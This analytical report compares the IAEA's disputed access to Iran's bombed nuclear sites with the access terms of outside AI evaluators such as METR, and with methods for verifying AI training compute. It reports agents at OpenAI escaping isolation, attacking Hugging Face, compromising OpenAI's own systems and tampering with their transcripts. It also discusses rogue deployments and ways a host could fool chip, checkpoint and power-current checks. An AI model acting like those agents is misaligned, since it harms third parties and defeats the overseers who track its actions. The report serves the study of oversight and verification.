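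Iran's practical argument was plainly right at times. The IAEA stopped work when the attacks began in June 2025, and again on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched a new war. But the argument does not explain everything Iran refused. On 18 February, ten days before the new attacks, the agency had asked to examine the design of the Isfahan enrichment plant. It offered to do this at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation, so inspectors would not have had to go near a bombed tunnel. Iran could also have written a report on its uranium without letting inspectors in.

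The inspection at Bushehr also weakens Iran's case. Iran reported attacks on the site four times in March and April 2026, and satellite pictures showed a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Inspectors nevertheless worked there from 1 to 3 June with Iran's cooperation, so danger evidently didn't rule out an inspection when Iran wanted one. Bushehr was an easy case, though, because its reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to less than 5% and inspecting it reveals little that an enemy would want to know.

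In remarks reported by bne IntelliNews, Araghchi made the legal argument that the safeguards agreement was written for normal circumstances. General treaty law lets states suspend some obligations if performance becomes impossible or circumstances change fundamentally, but only in narrow cases. Iran's position is awkward because Iran says it remains committed to the agreement but decides for itself when conditions are normal enough to apply it. If every host could do that, an inspecting body would lose its rights in the crises when governments most want to know where the uranium is.

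Iran's best argument is that reporting where it keeps its surviving uranium may tell its enemies where to bomb. The November 2025 resolution asked Grossi to include the locations of Iran's uranium in his reports to the Board and to send those reports to the Security Council. The United States sits on both bodies. Journalists at Reuters and the Associated Press obtained a confidential IAEA report on the day the agency circulated it in November 2026. Iran has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

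An earlier incident had added to the mistrust. In May 2025, two IAEA inspectors at the Fordow enrichment plant took pages describing its interior back to Vienna instead of leaving them at the agency's office on the site. The agency returned the pages and said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. Iran withdrew its approval of both inspectors, and the agency called the withdrawal unjustified.

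Fear of bombing therefore gives Iran a reason to refuse inspections even if it isn't diverting uranium, so the refusal is weaker evidence of diversion than it would have been before the attacks. The fear doesn't make the refusal lawful, and it suggests a narrower remedy than closing the plants to inspectors. For example, Iran could ask to restrict who learns the locations and still let inspectors count the material. The IAEA has offered to discuss Iran's security concerns since August 2025, but by February 2026 Iran had not agreed to begin talks about the bombed plants.

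### The June 2026 memorandum

On 17 June 2026 the presidents of Iran and the United States signed a memorandum to end the war. In the eighth of its 14 paragraphs, the two countries agreed to decide what to do with the enriched uranium through a mechanism they would work out later. At a minimum, Iran would dilute it on site "under the supervision of the IAEA" (NPR, *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement*, 2026).

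A week later Grossi said that this settled the matter. He said that supervision required inspections, so they would happen, and that it was not essential whether they began in two days or ten. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, replied that the two countries would decide such questions only in a final agreement, after the United States took practical steps to end its sanctions. Mint reported both statements.

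Grossi was right about the logic, since nobody can supervise the dilution of uranium without seeing it. But the text supported Gharibabadi on the timing. The memorandum does not mention inspections at all. Several things had to happen before the IAEA supervised anything:

1. The United States began lifting its naval blockade, allowing oil exports and releasing frozen funds, and both sides stopped fighting and reopened shipping.
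2. Talks on a final deal began, with 60 days to finish unless both sides extended them.
3. The two countries agreed on a mechanism for the uranium and a schedule tied to the end of sanctions.
4. The final deal confirmed all this.

In the meantime, Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was. Iran could argue that this included keeping the bombed plants closed, because they were closed when it signed. The Cairo agreement had at least stated that the safeguards agreement still applied, but the memorandum did not, and the IAEA had not signed it. Two governments cannot cancel the agency's rights by omitting them, but the omission made it easier for Iran to treat inspection as a concession to offer in the final deal.

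The memorandum lasted three weeks. Donald Trump declared it over on 8 July, and Iran announced on 19 July that it was responding in kind because the United States had stopped carrying out its side of the agreement. Both dates come from a Persian summary of a later IAEA report, Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). During the same period, Iran did not let inspectors into the Tehran Research Reactor or a neighbouring laboratory, both of which it had opened to them the previous autumn.

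### The referral to the Security Council

On 9 September 2026, exactly a year after the signing in Cairo, the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral of Iran in 20 years. The resolution passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against it (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

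The Board based its referral on its finding of 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks, that Iran was in non-compliance for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The resolution also mentioned the Board's more recent demand for access to the remaining uranium. Iran's refusal to open the bombed plants therefore added to the pressure for a referral but was not its formal basis.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany argued that the IAEA's Statute required the Board to report non-compliance, and that the Board had put this off at every meeting since June 2025 to give Iran time. They said in their joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK Government, 2026), that the resolution served "one narrow purpose". Iran called the resolution political and blamed the situation on American and Israeli aggression. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in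 the same week the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan. Iran was unlikely to open its most sensitive plants during such fighting.

The Board referred Iran to the Security Council 454 days after finding it in non-compliance, whereas in 1993 it took both steps against North Korea on the same day. The delay allowed time for diplomacy, but Iran also learned that refusing access would bring another resolution and another three-month wait. By the time of the referral, the Council had little left to threaten Iran with, because the UN sanctions had returned a year earlier and Russia and China could veto anything new.

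### The position in November 2026

Iran told the IAEA on 3 November that American threats to attack its nuclear plants still made normal inspections impossible, but that it would resume them fully as soon as legal and practical conditions allowed. The agency replied that it could return at short notice. According to a statement by the four Western powers in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the agency has also said that no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors out of the bombed plants.

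At another Board meeting on 19 November, those four powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". Grossi reported that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). A year earlier, they had also been visiting laboratories and research reactors in Tehran and Isfahan.

According to Tabnak, Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October that revisiting the Cairo agreement could help with the practical problems at the bombed plants. He has also urged Iran to consider gradual technical steps. The practical problems are real, and include how to enter a collapsed building safely. But a second Cairo agreement would probably fail like the first unless it set dates for Iran's report and the first visit, and did not let Iran cancel both over a third country's actions. Iran has little reason to accept such terms while it expects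 more attacks.

Delay also makes the eventual inspection harder. Satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic in early 2026 at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the 60% material remains at one site, but it cannot check. If inspectors returned and found 390 kg of the 440.9 kg, the missing 51 kg would contain about 30 kg of uranium-235, enough for a bomb by the agency's measure. Iran could say the bombing had buried or scattered it, and after so long without access, the inspectors might be unable to tell whether that was true.

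## Access terms when outsiders investigate AI companies

An AI company usually has no duty to admit outside evaluators until it signs a contract with them, so it can settle the limits on their access before they arrive. Iran, by contrast, had a treaty duty to admit inspectors and disputed when that duty applied. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes the terms of its work along with the results. In 2026 it reported on three assessments that depended on access inside AI companies.

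METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* also lists 15 evaluations of particular models since 2023. The developers took part in 12. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which METR could study without permission because anyone can download their weights. METR does need a company's permission to study a model the company hasn't released, or an accident on the company's own computers.

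### What OpenAI agreed to

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, on a set of hacking exercises. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access.

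On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What were their main actions, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the exercise itself contribute to the behaviour?

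The first six questions resemble ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Three topics from METR's earlier proposal are missing: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The team could therefore ask whether the exercise had encouraged the agents to misbehave, but not whether OpenAI's training had.

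The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, according to Redwood's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI also set the period under investigation. It said a model first gained administrator access to the agents' messaging system on 26 June, the start date, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July, the end date. The records supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. OpenAI had said at a security conference that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they went on compromising its own systems after 13 July. The period therefore covered the attack on Hugging Face but left out the later part of the attack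 on OpenAI. Russia had used a narrow definition of a "site" to similar effect at its biological plants.

### From two days to six

The first plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices. The company supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. Such a search works well for studying the attack, but it can miss agents that used the message board for other purposes.

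METR sent OpenAI a first report that raised questions about how the company had put the data together, and OpenAI invited the team back on 5 and 6 August to answer them. METR noted in its second report that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited the team again on 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, this time from a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the main message board. The two sets overlapped, so the team had about 1,300 transcripts in total.

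The team could then check whether anything important was missing. It took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If OpenAI had left out the transcripts behind a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 would have had no match. The IAEA caught North Korea with a similar comparison, when the declared plutonium didn't match the waste. In OpenAI's case both records came from the host, which makes the check weaker, but forging two large records that agree would be much harder for a company than leaving some files out of one.

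OpenAI was generous in other ways. Nine of its researchers talked to the team in some depth, and it let the team run its models ten times as fast as before.

OpenAI widened access after the agreement, whereas access in Iraq and Iran had narrowed. But OpenAI had no duty to do this. In Hohfeld's terms, METR had a permission, which OpenAI chose to enlarge. If OpenAI had refused after the first visit, the team could have published a report based on 285 transcripts, with a warning about the gaps. OpenAI may have agreed partly because a public complaint about incomplete data would have been embarrassing. An evaluator that can describe the limits of its access has some leverage even without a right to more.

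### What the team could not do for itself

The team could not query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just helped to hack another company. It also meant that the team could study what the agents had done but couldn't run the experiment again with one thing changed, such as a task that was possible to solve. (METR believes that many of the agents had impossible ones.)

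The team also couldn't retrieve data from OpenAI's systems directly. It had to request data, and OpenAI decided what to hand over. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. But the agents had tampered with small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. The examples the team found were obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler tampering.

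The team also depended on the host for its main tool. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), far more than three people could read in six days, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model made up about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. METR found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. The team saw no sign that the model lied, but wasn't confident they would have noticed.

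Britain and Norway faced much the same difficulty with their plutonium detector. METR could have used another company's model to recheck a sample, but OpenAI would have had to give a rival's system access to its transcripts. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would avoid that, though it would probably be worse at interpreting them.

METR also depended on OpenAI financially. It took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. Few non-profits could spend that much on one investigation, so in practice the amount of evidence anyone read depended on how much free credit OpenAI provided.

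### What OpenAI could remove

The team was free to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private report, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. That context might have helped readers, because the agreement had already put the causes of the behaviour in training out of scope.

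OpenAI also commented on the draft. The Ukrainian news outlet RBC-Ukraine, summarising a Reuters report, wrote that OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis. According to METR's slightly different account, OpenAI gave feedback and METR made the changes. The difference matters because an evaluator can reject feedback, unlike a redaction. Still, readers can't easily tell how firmly METR resisted.

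### Two other METR assessments

Earlier in the year, METR had run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to shut down.

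In November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of it, including the access terms, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| | Four companies, February to March | Anthropic, August to October |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One month | 11 weeks |
| Access | The companies' most capable internal models, with their unedited reasoning, and information on how staff used and monitored AI | Scores of unreleased models, figures on computing and algorithms, surveys, internal documents and about 15 interviews |
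| Gaps in access | Any company could withdraw silently | Interviews avoided some sensitive topics, and Anthropic held back a few items |
| Company's control over the report | It could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, but had no right to approve the report | It could redact any non-public information |
| What METR could tell readers | Which redactions mattered a great deal, in its own judgement | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |

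The pilot gave METR more freedom to publish than some earlier agreements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, but they could not edit it. However, each company could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce the withdrawal, so each company still had a kind of veto over its inclusion in the report.

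Suppose six companies join such an exercise, METR finds serious weaknesses at two, and those two leave. Readers see four companies with tolerable results and cannot tell that the worst cases are missing. METR offered the silent exit to get companies to join a process none of them had tried before, which is understandable for a pilot. Publishing the list of participants on the first day of a later round could fix this. Some companies might then refuse to join, but their refusal would be visible.

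### The redactions in the Anthropic report

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR published that conclusion freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

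Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, and he accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have revealed commercial secrets and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

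This is a better reason than trade secrecy alone, and it resembles one of the grounds for managed access in nuclear inspections. But Anthropic decided for itself which passages met the description, in the same month that it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its agreement let METR reach its own conclusion but didn't guarantee that METR could show anyone else the basis for it.

The evidence left after redaction includes an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the index is Anthropic's own, and the calculation includes models that it has not released, so outsiders can't repeat it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions limited how METR could convey more detailed estimates. METR admitted that the public has to rely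 on its judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The redacted evidence may make an even stronger case for rapid acceleration, as Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying. But METR said, in a statement that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, that much of this evidence allowed several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

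### How independent is METR?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

METR's reply deals with money, but a more serious criticism concerns access. A reader commented on METR's post about the February to March pilot that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR largely concedes this. In the pilot, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In the OpenAI investigation, the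 researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators after an accident, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions in both cases.

Some evidence supports METR's side. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, objecting, among other things, to Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey. Three months later Anthropic gave METR the access for the November assessment, so this blunt public criticism did not end METR's access. The November findings were also awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for AI progress to slow down.

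The dependence therefore most likely affects smaller things, such as tone and the choice of which redactions to contest. Those effects are also the hardest for outsiders to detect. METR deserves credit for disclosing the pressure, but readers can't tell from the disclosure which sentences the pressure affected.

### The redaction summary statement

METR puts a short notice, which it calls a redaction summary statement, at the top of these reports. In the notices for the OpenAI and pilot reports, METR said that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from what the text noted. In the notice for the November report, it warned that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. METR added a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

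Similarly, if a company withholds records from a financial auditor, the auditor qualifies its opinion or declines to give one, and investors can draw their own conclusions. METR's notice stops a company from presenting a heavily edited report as complete. If these notices are honest, and there is no particular reason to doubt that they are, they make a redaction right much less harmful.

Statements about redactions are only a partial remedy, though. METR decides what counts as important, and in the pilot some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. A statement also covers only what METR saw and wrote down, so readers can't learn from it about a document that the company never mentioned.

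In March 2026, METR (2026) also tried a more precise method when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The published version had five redactions, each labelled with a reason, and METR had read the redacted passages. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. METR again had access to the redacted passages, along with a confidential supplement, for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined another Anthropic report.

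Checking labels one by one works for five short passages but would be laborious for most of a 100-page report. When so much is secret, it would be better to give the full text to a body that can keep it confidential, much as the IAEA's Board receives findings that the host can't edit. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the material from Anthropic. A subpoena would give the material to readers Anthropic had not chosen, but Congress leaks too, and its members would need experts to interpret it.

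### Four levels of assurance

The three METR assessments differ in length and depth, but readers can easily give them equal weight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose many co-authors include several METR employees, proposes a scale to prevent this. The scale runs from black-box access, in which auditors can only query a model, to white-box access, in which they can examine its weights and internal activity. Grey-box access lies between the two.

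| Level | Length | Typical access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, and a little internal information | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, sample logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
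| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or the hardware supply |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They very loosely estimate that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more. Paying for the free credits at OpenAI alone would have used up most of a first-level budget. In January 2026 they considered the fourth level infeasible, but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily.

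The scale is for audits, so it doesn't neatly fit the investigation at OpenAI, which was an inquiry into one event. Six days is less than the first level requires, and the team couldn't query the main model. But the team relied mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's statements, as is characteristic of the second level. The findings about the message board therefore deserve more confidence than those of a typical first-level audit, but the investigation provides very little assurance about OpenAI as a whole.

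The February to March pilot fits the first level, though it looked at each company more broadly than that level requires. The Anthropic assessment comes closest to the second level because it lasted 11 weeks and included interviews and records of computing use. But it covered only one subject, and Anthropic's staff collected much of the data and did some of the analysis. A second-level auditor would also repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the models examined are the ones in use.

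None of the three could have exposed a company determined to deceive. That takes at least the third level, where the auditor may examine anything it is worried about. Moving from the second level to the third therefore requires that substantive right as well as more time and better tools.

The scale also measures the auditor's confidence, and after heavy redaction a reader may have much less evidence than the auditor did. Of the three assessments, the Anthropic one probably gave METR the most confidence but is the hardest for anyone else to check.

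If a company denies access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences, as financial auditing standards allow. They also propose independent mediation for disputes. As in inspections of chemical plants, an adverse inference is fair only once the auditor has offered a way to protect an honest company's secrets.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work permanently inside the company. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company had chosen Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business. The evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff.

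This would address several of the problems at OpenAI. An evaluator who is already in the building doesn't need an invitation after an accident, and can learn which records exist before asking for them. But Anthropic acknowledged that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Until a contract settles those points, access "comparable to an employee's" is only an intention. An employer can also revoke an employee's access at any time.

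Funding is another weakness. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly at first, though it wants pooled or government money in the long run. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said evaluators should have no other significant business with the AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture may struggle to meet the first condition because it helps businesses across many industries deploy AI.

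### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication in private negotiations, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

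Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got used to each other. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, only to have confidential information redacted, and that evaluators could disclose whether there had been major redactions.

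OpenAI's position is close to the terms METR already had. Anthropic's is odder, because an approval right does the most damage when the evaluator is new and has the least reputation to protect it and the most to lose from a quarrel. A company could also keep its approval right by repeatedly choosing new evaluators. The rule would be safer if the right lapsed at a fixed point, such as after one year or the second report.

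The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. Evaluators might carry secrets to a competitor, and they often need to know how a model works to judge its risks. One proposal would have company employees observe the evaluators at work. Chemical inspectors already accept that arrangement in interviews, though it makes the interviews somewhat less candid. A second proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another simultaneously. That would protect secrets, but it would make companies harder to compare and tie each evaluator more closely to one company.

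A public promise of editorial independence doesn't settle what an evaluator may publish. Reuters saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If an evaluator signs a contract with that clause and later quotes Amodei's essay in a dispute, the company can cite the clause in response.

### Where the law gives a right of access

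The US government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. RBC-Ukraine reported that President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence in late September 2026. It provides for independent reviews but gives no clear instructions for conducting them. The government also has a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, officials briefed a handful of companies on the framework and told them the government would not publish it. Companies that weren't briefed may stay out because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

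The IAEA's plant-by-plant arrangements are also confidential, but the treaties that govern them are public. Under the American framework, outsiders can't tell whether a participating company has made the government any enforceable promises or has only agreed to talk.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further, allowing the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the company's documents don't show whether it complies, or to investigate serious risks. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers to fine took effect in August 2026.

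This is a substantive right, because the Commission can start the process and penalize a refusal. But the right belongs to the Commission, so METR could use it only if the Commission appointed METR. The right also covers models that companies place on the European market, so it may not extend to an internal research model like the one in the Hugging Face attack.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Companies that sign agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with some exceptions, but they choose the evaluators and negotiate the contracts.

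Any law that merely orders companies to commission audits will have the same gap. It would give the auditor a legal reason to be there but let the company write the questions, pick the dates and redact. To close the gap, the law would have to let the auditor see whatever is relevant to its question and send an unedited report to a regulator.

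## Inspection terms for verifying AI training compute

A regulator with the right to see anything relevant would still have to know what to ask for. Rules for advanced AI often depend on training compute, because large training runs need chips, buildings and electricity that outsiders can observe. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on companies to report their own compute, and that none had an independent technical way to check the figures.

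To check such a figure, inspectors must establish how many chips a site holds, what the host used them for, and whether the host has other sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a host that wants to cheat will pick the check it is most likely to evade. Perfect records from one data centre are little use if the forbidden training happened in another.

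### What a count of chips establishes

Suppose the data centre described earlier had 20,000 chips instead of 10,000, with the same speed of 10^15 operations per second per chip (roughly that of Nvidia's H100) and the same 40% utilisation. It would perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 6 × 10^25 in 90 days. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about two weeks.

If inspectors could only count the chips, they would learn only the maximum amount of computation the site could have done. Even at full speed, 20,000 of these chips can't perform more than about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a count is enough to rule out a run of 10^27. But the site may have done far less than the maximum. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, which in this example means anything from 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The chips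 might also have been used only to answer customers' questions, with no training at all. Inspectors need records or measurements to determine how much the chips were used and for what.

### Counting chips and keeping them counted

An inventory works much like nuclear accounting:

1. The host gives inspectors a register of its chips, with serial numbers and locations.
2. Inspectors choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips.
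3. They seal the server cases and install cameras, so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed.
4. On later visits they check the seals and compare the register with records of manufacture, sale and destruction.

Checking a random sample of chips keeps the inspectors' work manageable. If the host has secretly moved 1,000 of its 20,000 chips elsewhere, inspectors who ask to see 60 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

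The same method can't find unregistered chips, because inspectors draw serial numbers only from the register. To find those chips, they need to walk through the whole building, ideally with plans they checked during construction. The IAEA already checks the design of nuclear plants this way, partly to make sure there are no hidden rooms.

An inventory requires entry to every room and permission to leave seals and cameras behind. It doesn't require access to code or data, so it should be the easiest method for a company to accept.

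### Re-running part of the training

During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. Inspectors can use them to test a training record without repeating the whole run:

1. The host provides the training code, the data and the checkpoints.
2. Inspectors pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. They load the earlier checkpoint of each pair and run the code on the data that the host says came next.
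4. They compare the result with the later checkpoint.

The match will usually be approximate, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. Baker and colleagues report that in some experiments these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

If a run has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints and the host has faked 100 of them, re-running 20 chosen at random gives inspectors an 88% chance of catching at least one fake. Re-running 20 takes 2% of the original compute. For the 90-day run in the example, that would mean using 400 chips for 90 days, so inspectors would need a sizeable data centre of their own.

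A host could fake so little of a training record that a random sample would probably miss it. For example, it could join the records of two different runs, so that the only mismatch is at the join. It could also submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of the data. Inspectors can make this harder by insisting on a random starting point and a random data order, neither chosen by the host. They can also test every checkpoint, using little compute, to see whether the model has memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. A random data order also doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own data as it goes.

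Even an accurate record covers only the run it describes, so inspectors must also add up all the declared work and compare it with the total operations the chips performed. If the chips in the example performed 6 × 10^25 operations and the records account for 4 × 10^25, the remainder is enough for two runs at the EU's threshold. The host could hide the gap by exaggerating its declared work, perhaps by claiming it ran the same job twice. The comparison therefore needs a measurement that doesn't come from the host's own records.

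### Measuring the current

A counter inside each chip would measure compute most directly. The H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari considers those counters weak evidence if the chip's owner is dishonest, because they were designed for debugging and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

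Electricity use is easier to measure from outside. Training uses a lot of power for a long time, but so do climate simulations. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study measuring how often power readings would raise false alarms about training.

In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported measurements from one Nvidia H200 chip, taken with a sensor around a cable supplying its power. The sensor recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, ran a small language model, trained one or did other work.

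Two earlier studies in 2026, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and the other by Rahman and Tajdari, had taught software to recognise training from labelled examples. Kimpson reports that they reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but that detection fell as low as 43% against a disguise the software had never seen. Kimpson therefore taught the software only what the declared work looked like:

1. Record the current while the chip does each kind of declared work.
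2. Use separate recordings of declared work to set the level at which unfamiliar current counts as suspicious.
3. Monitor the chip in five-second windows, and raise an alarm when three out of five in a row look suspicious.

The software flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

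These are very good results for a first test, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of those 8.8 hours. At the same rate, 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and wait for many chips to raise them together. A large training run would presumably cause this, though Kimpson didn't test it. The model was also tiny by commercial standards, with 168 million weights, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Simple test programs that Kimpson classed as non-AI work set off the detector almost continuously.

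The most important finding for an access agreement is that the host could hide training by contaminating the recordings of declared work. The host controls the chip while inspectors make the recordings, so it could run some training at the same time. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the software missed all the training in the hardest case, where training ran alongside declared work. It also raised no extra false alarms that might have warned inspectors. The software still caught ordinary training, so testing it with a burst of ordinary training wouldn't have exposed the problem.

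Inspectors therefore need a right to supervise the recordings closely enough to know that no training is under way. They also need to return for more recordings, because with recordings from a single day, the software flagged 29% of the same work when it was done on other days. A host could easily present both requirements as technical details to settle later.

### Recording a data centre's traffic

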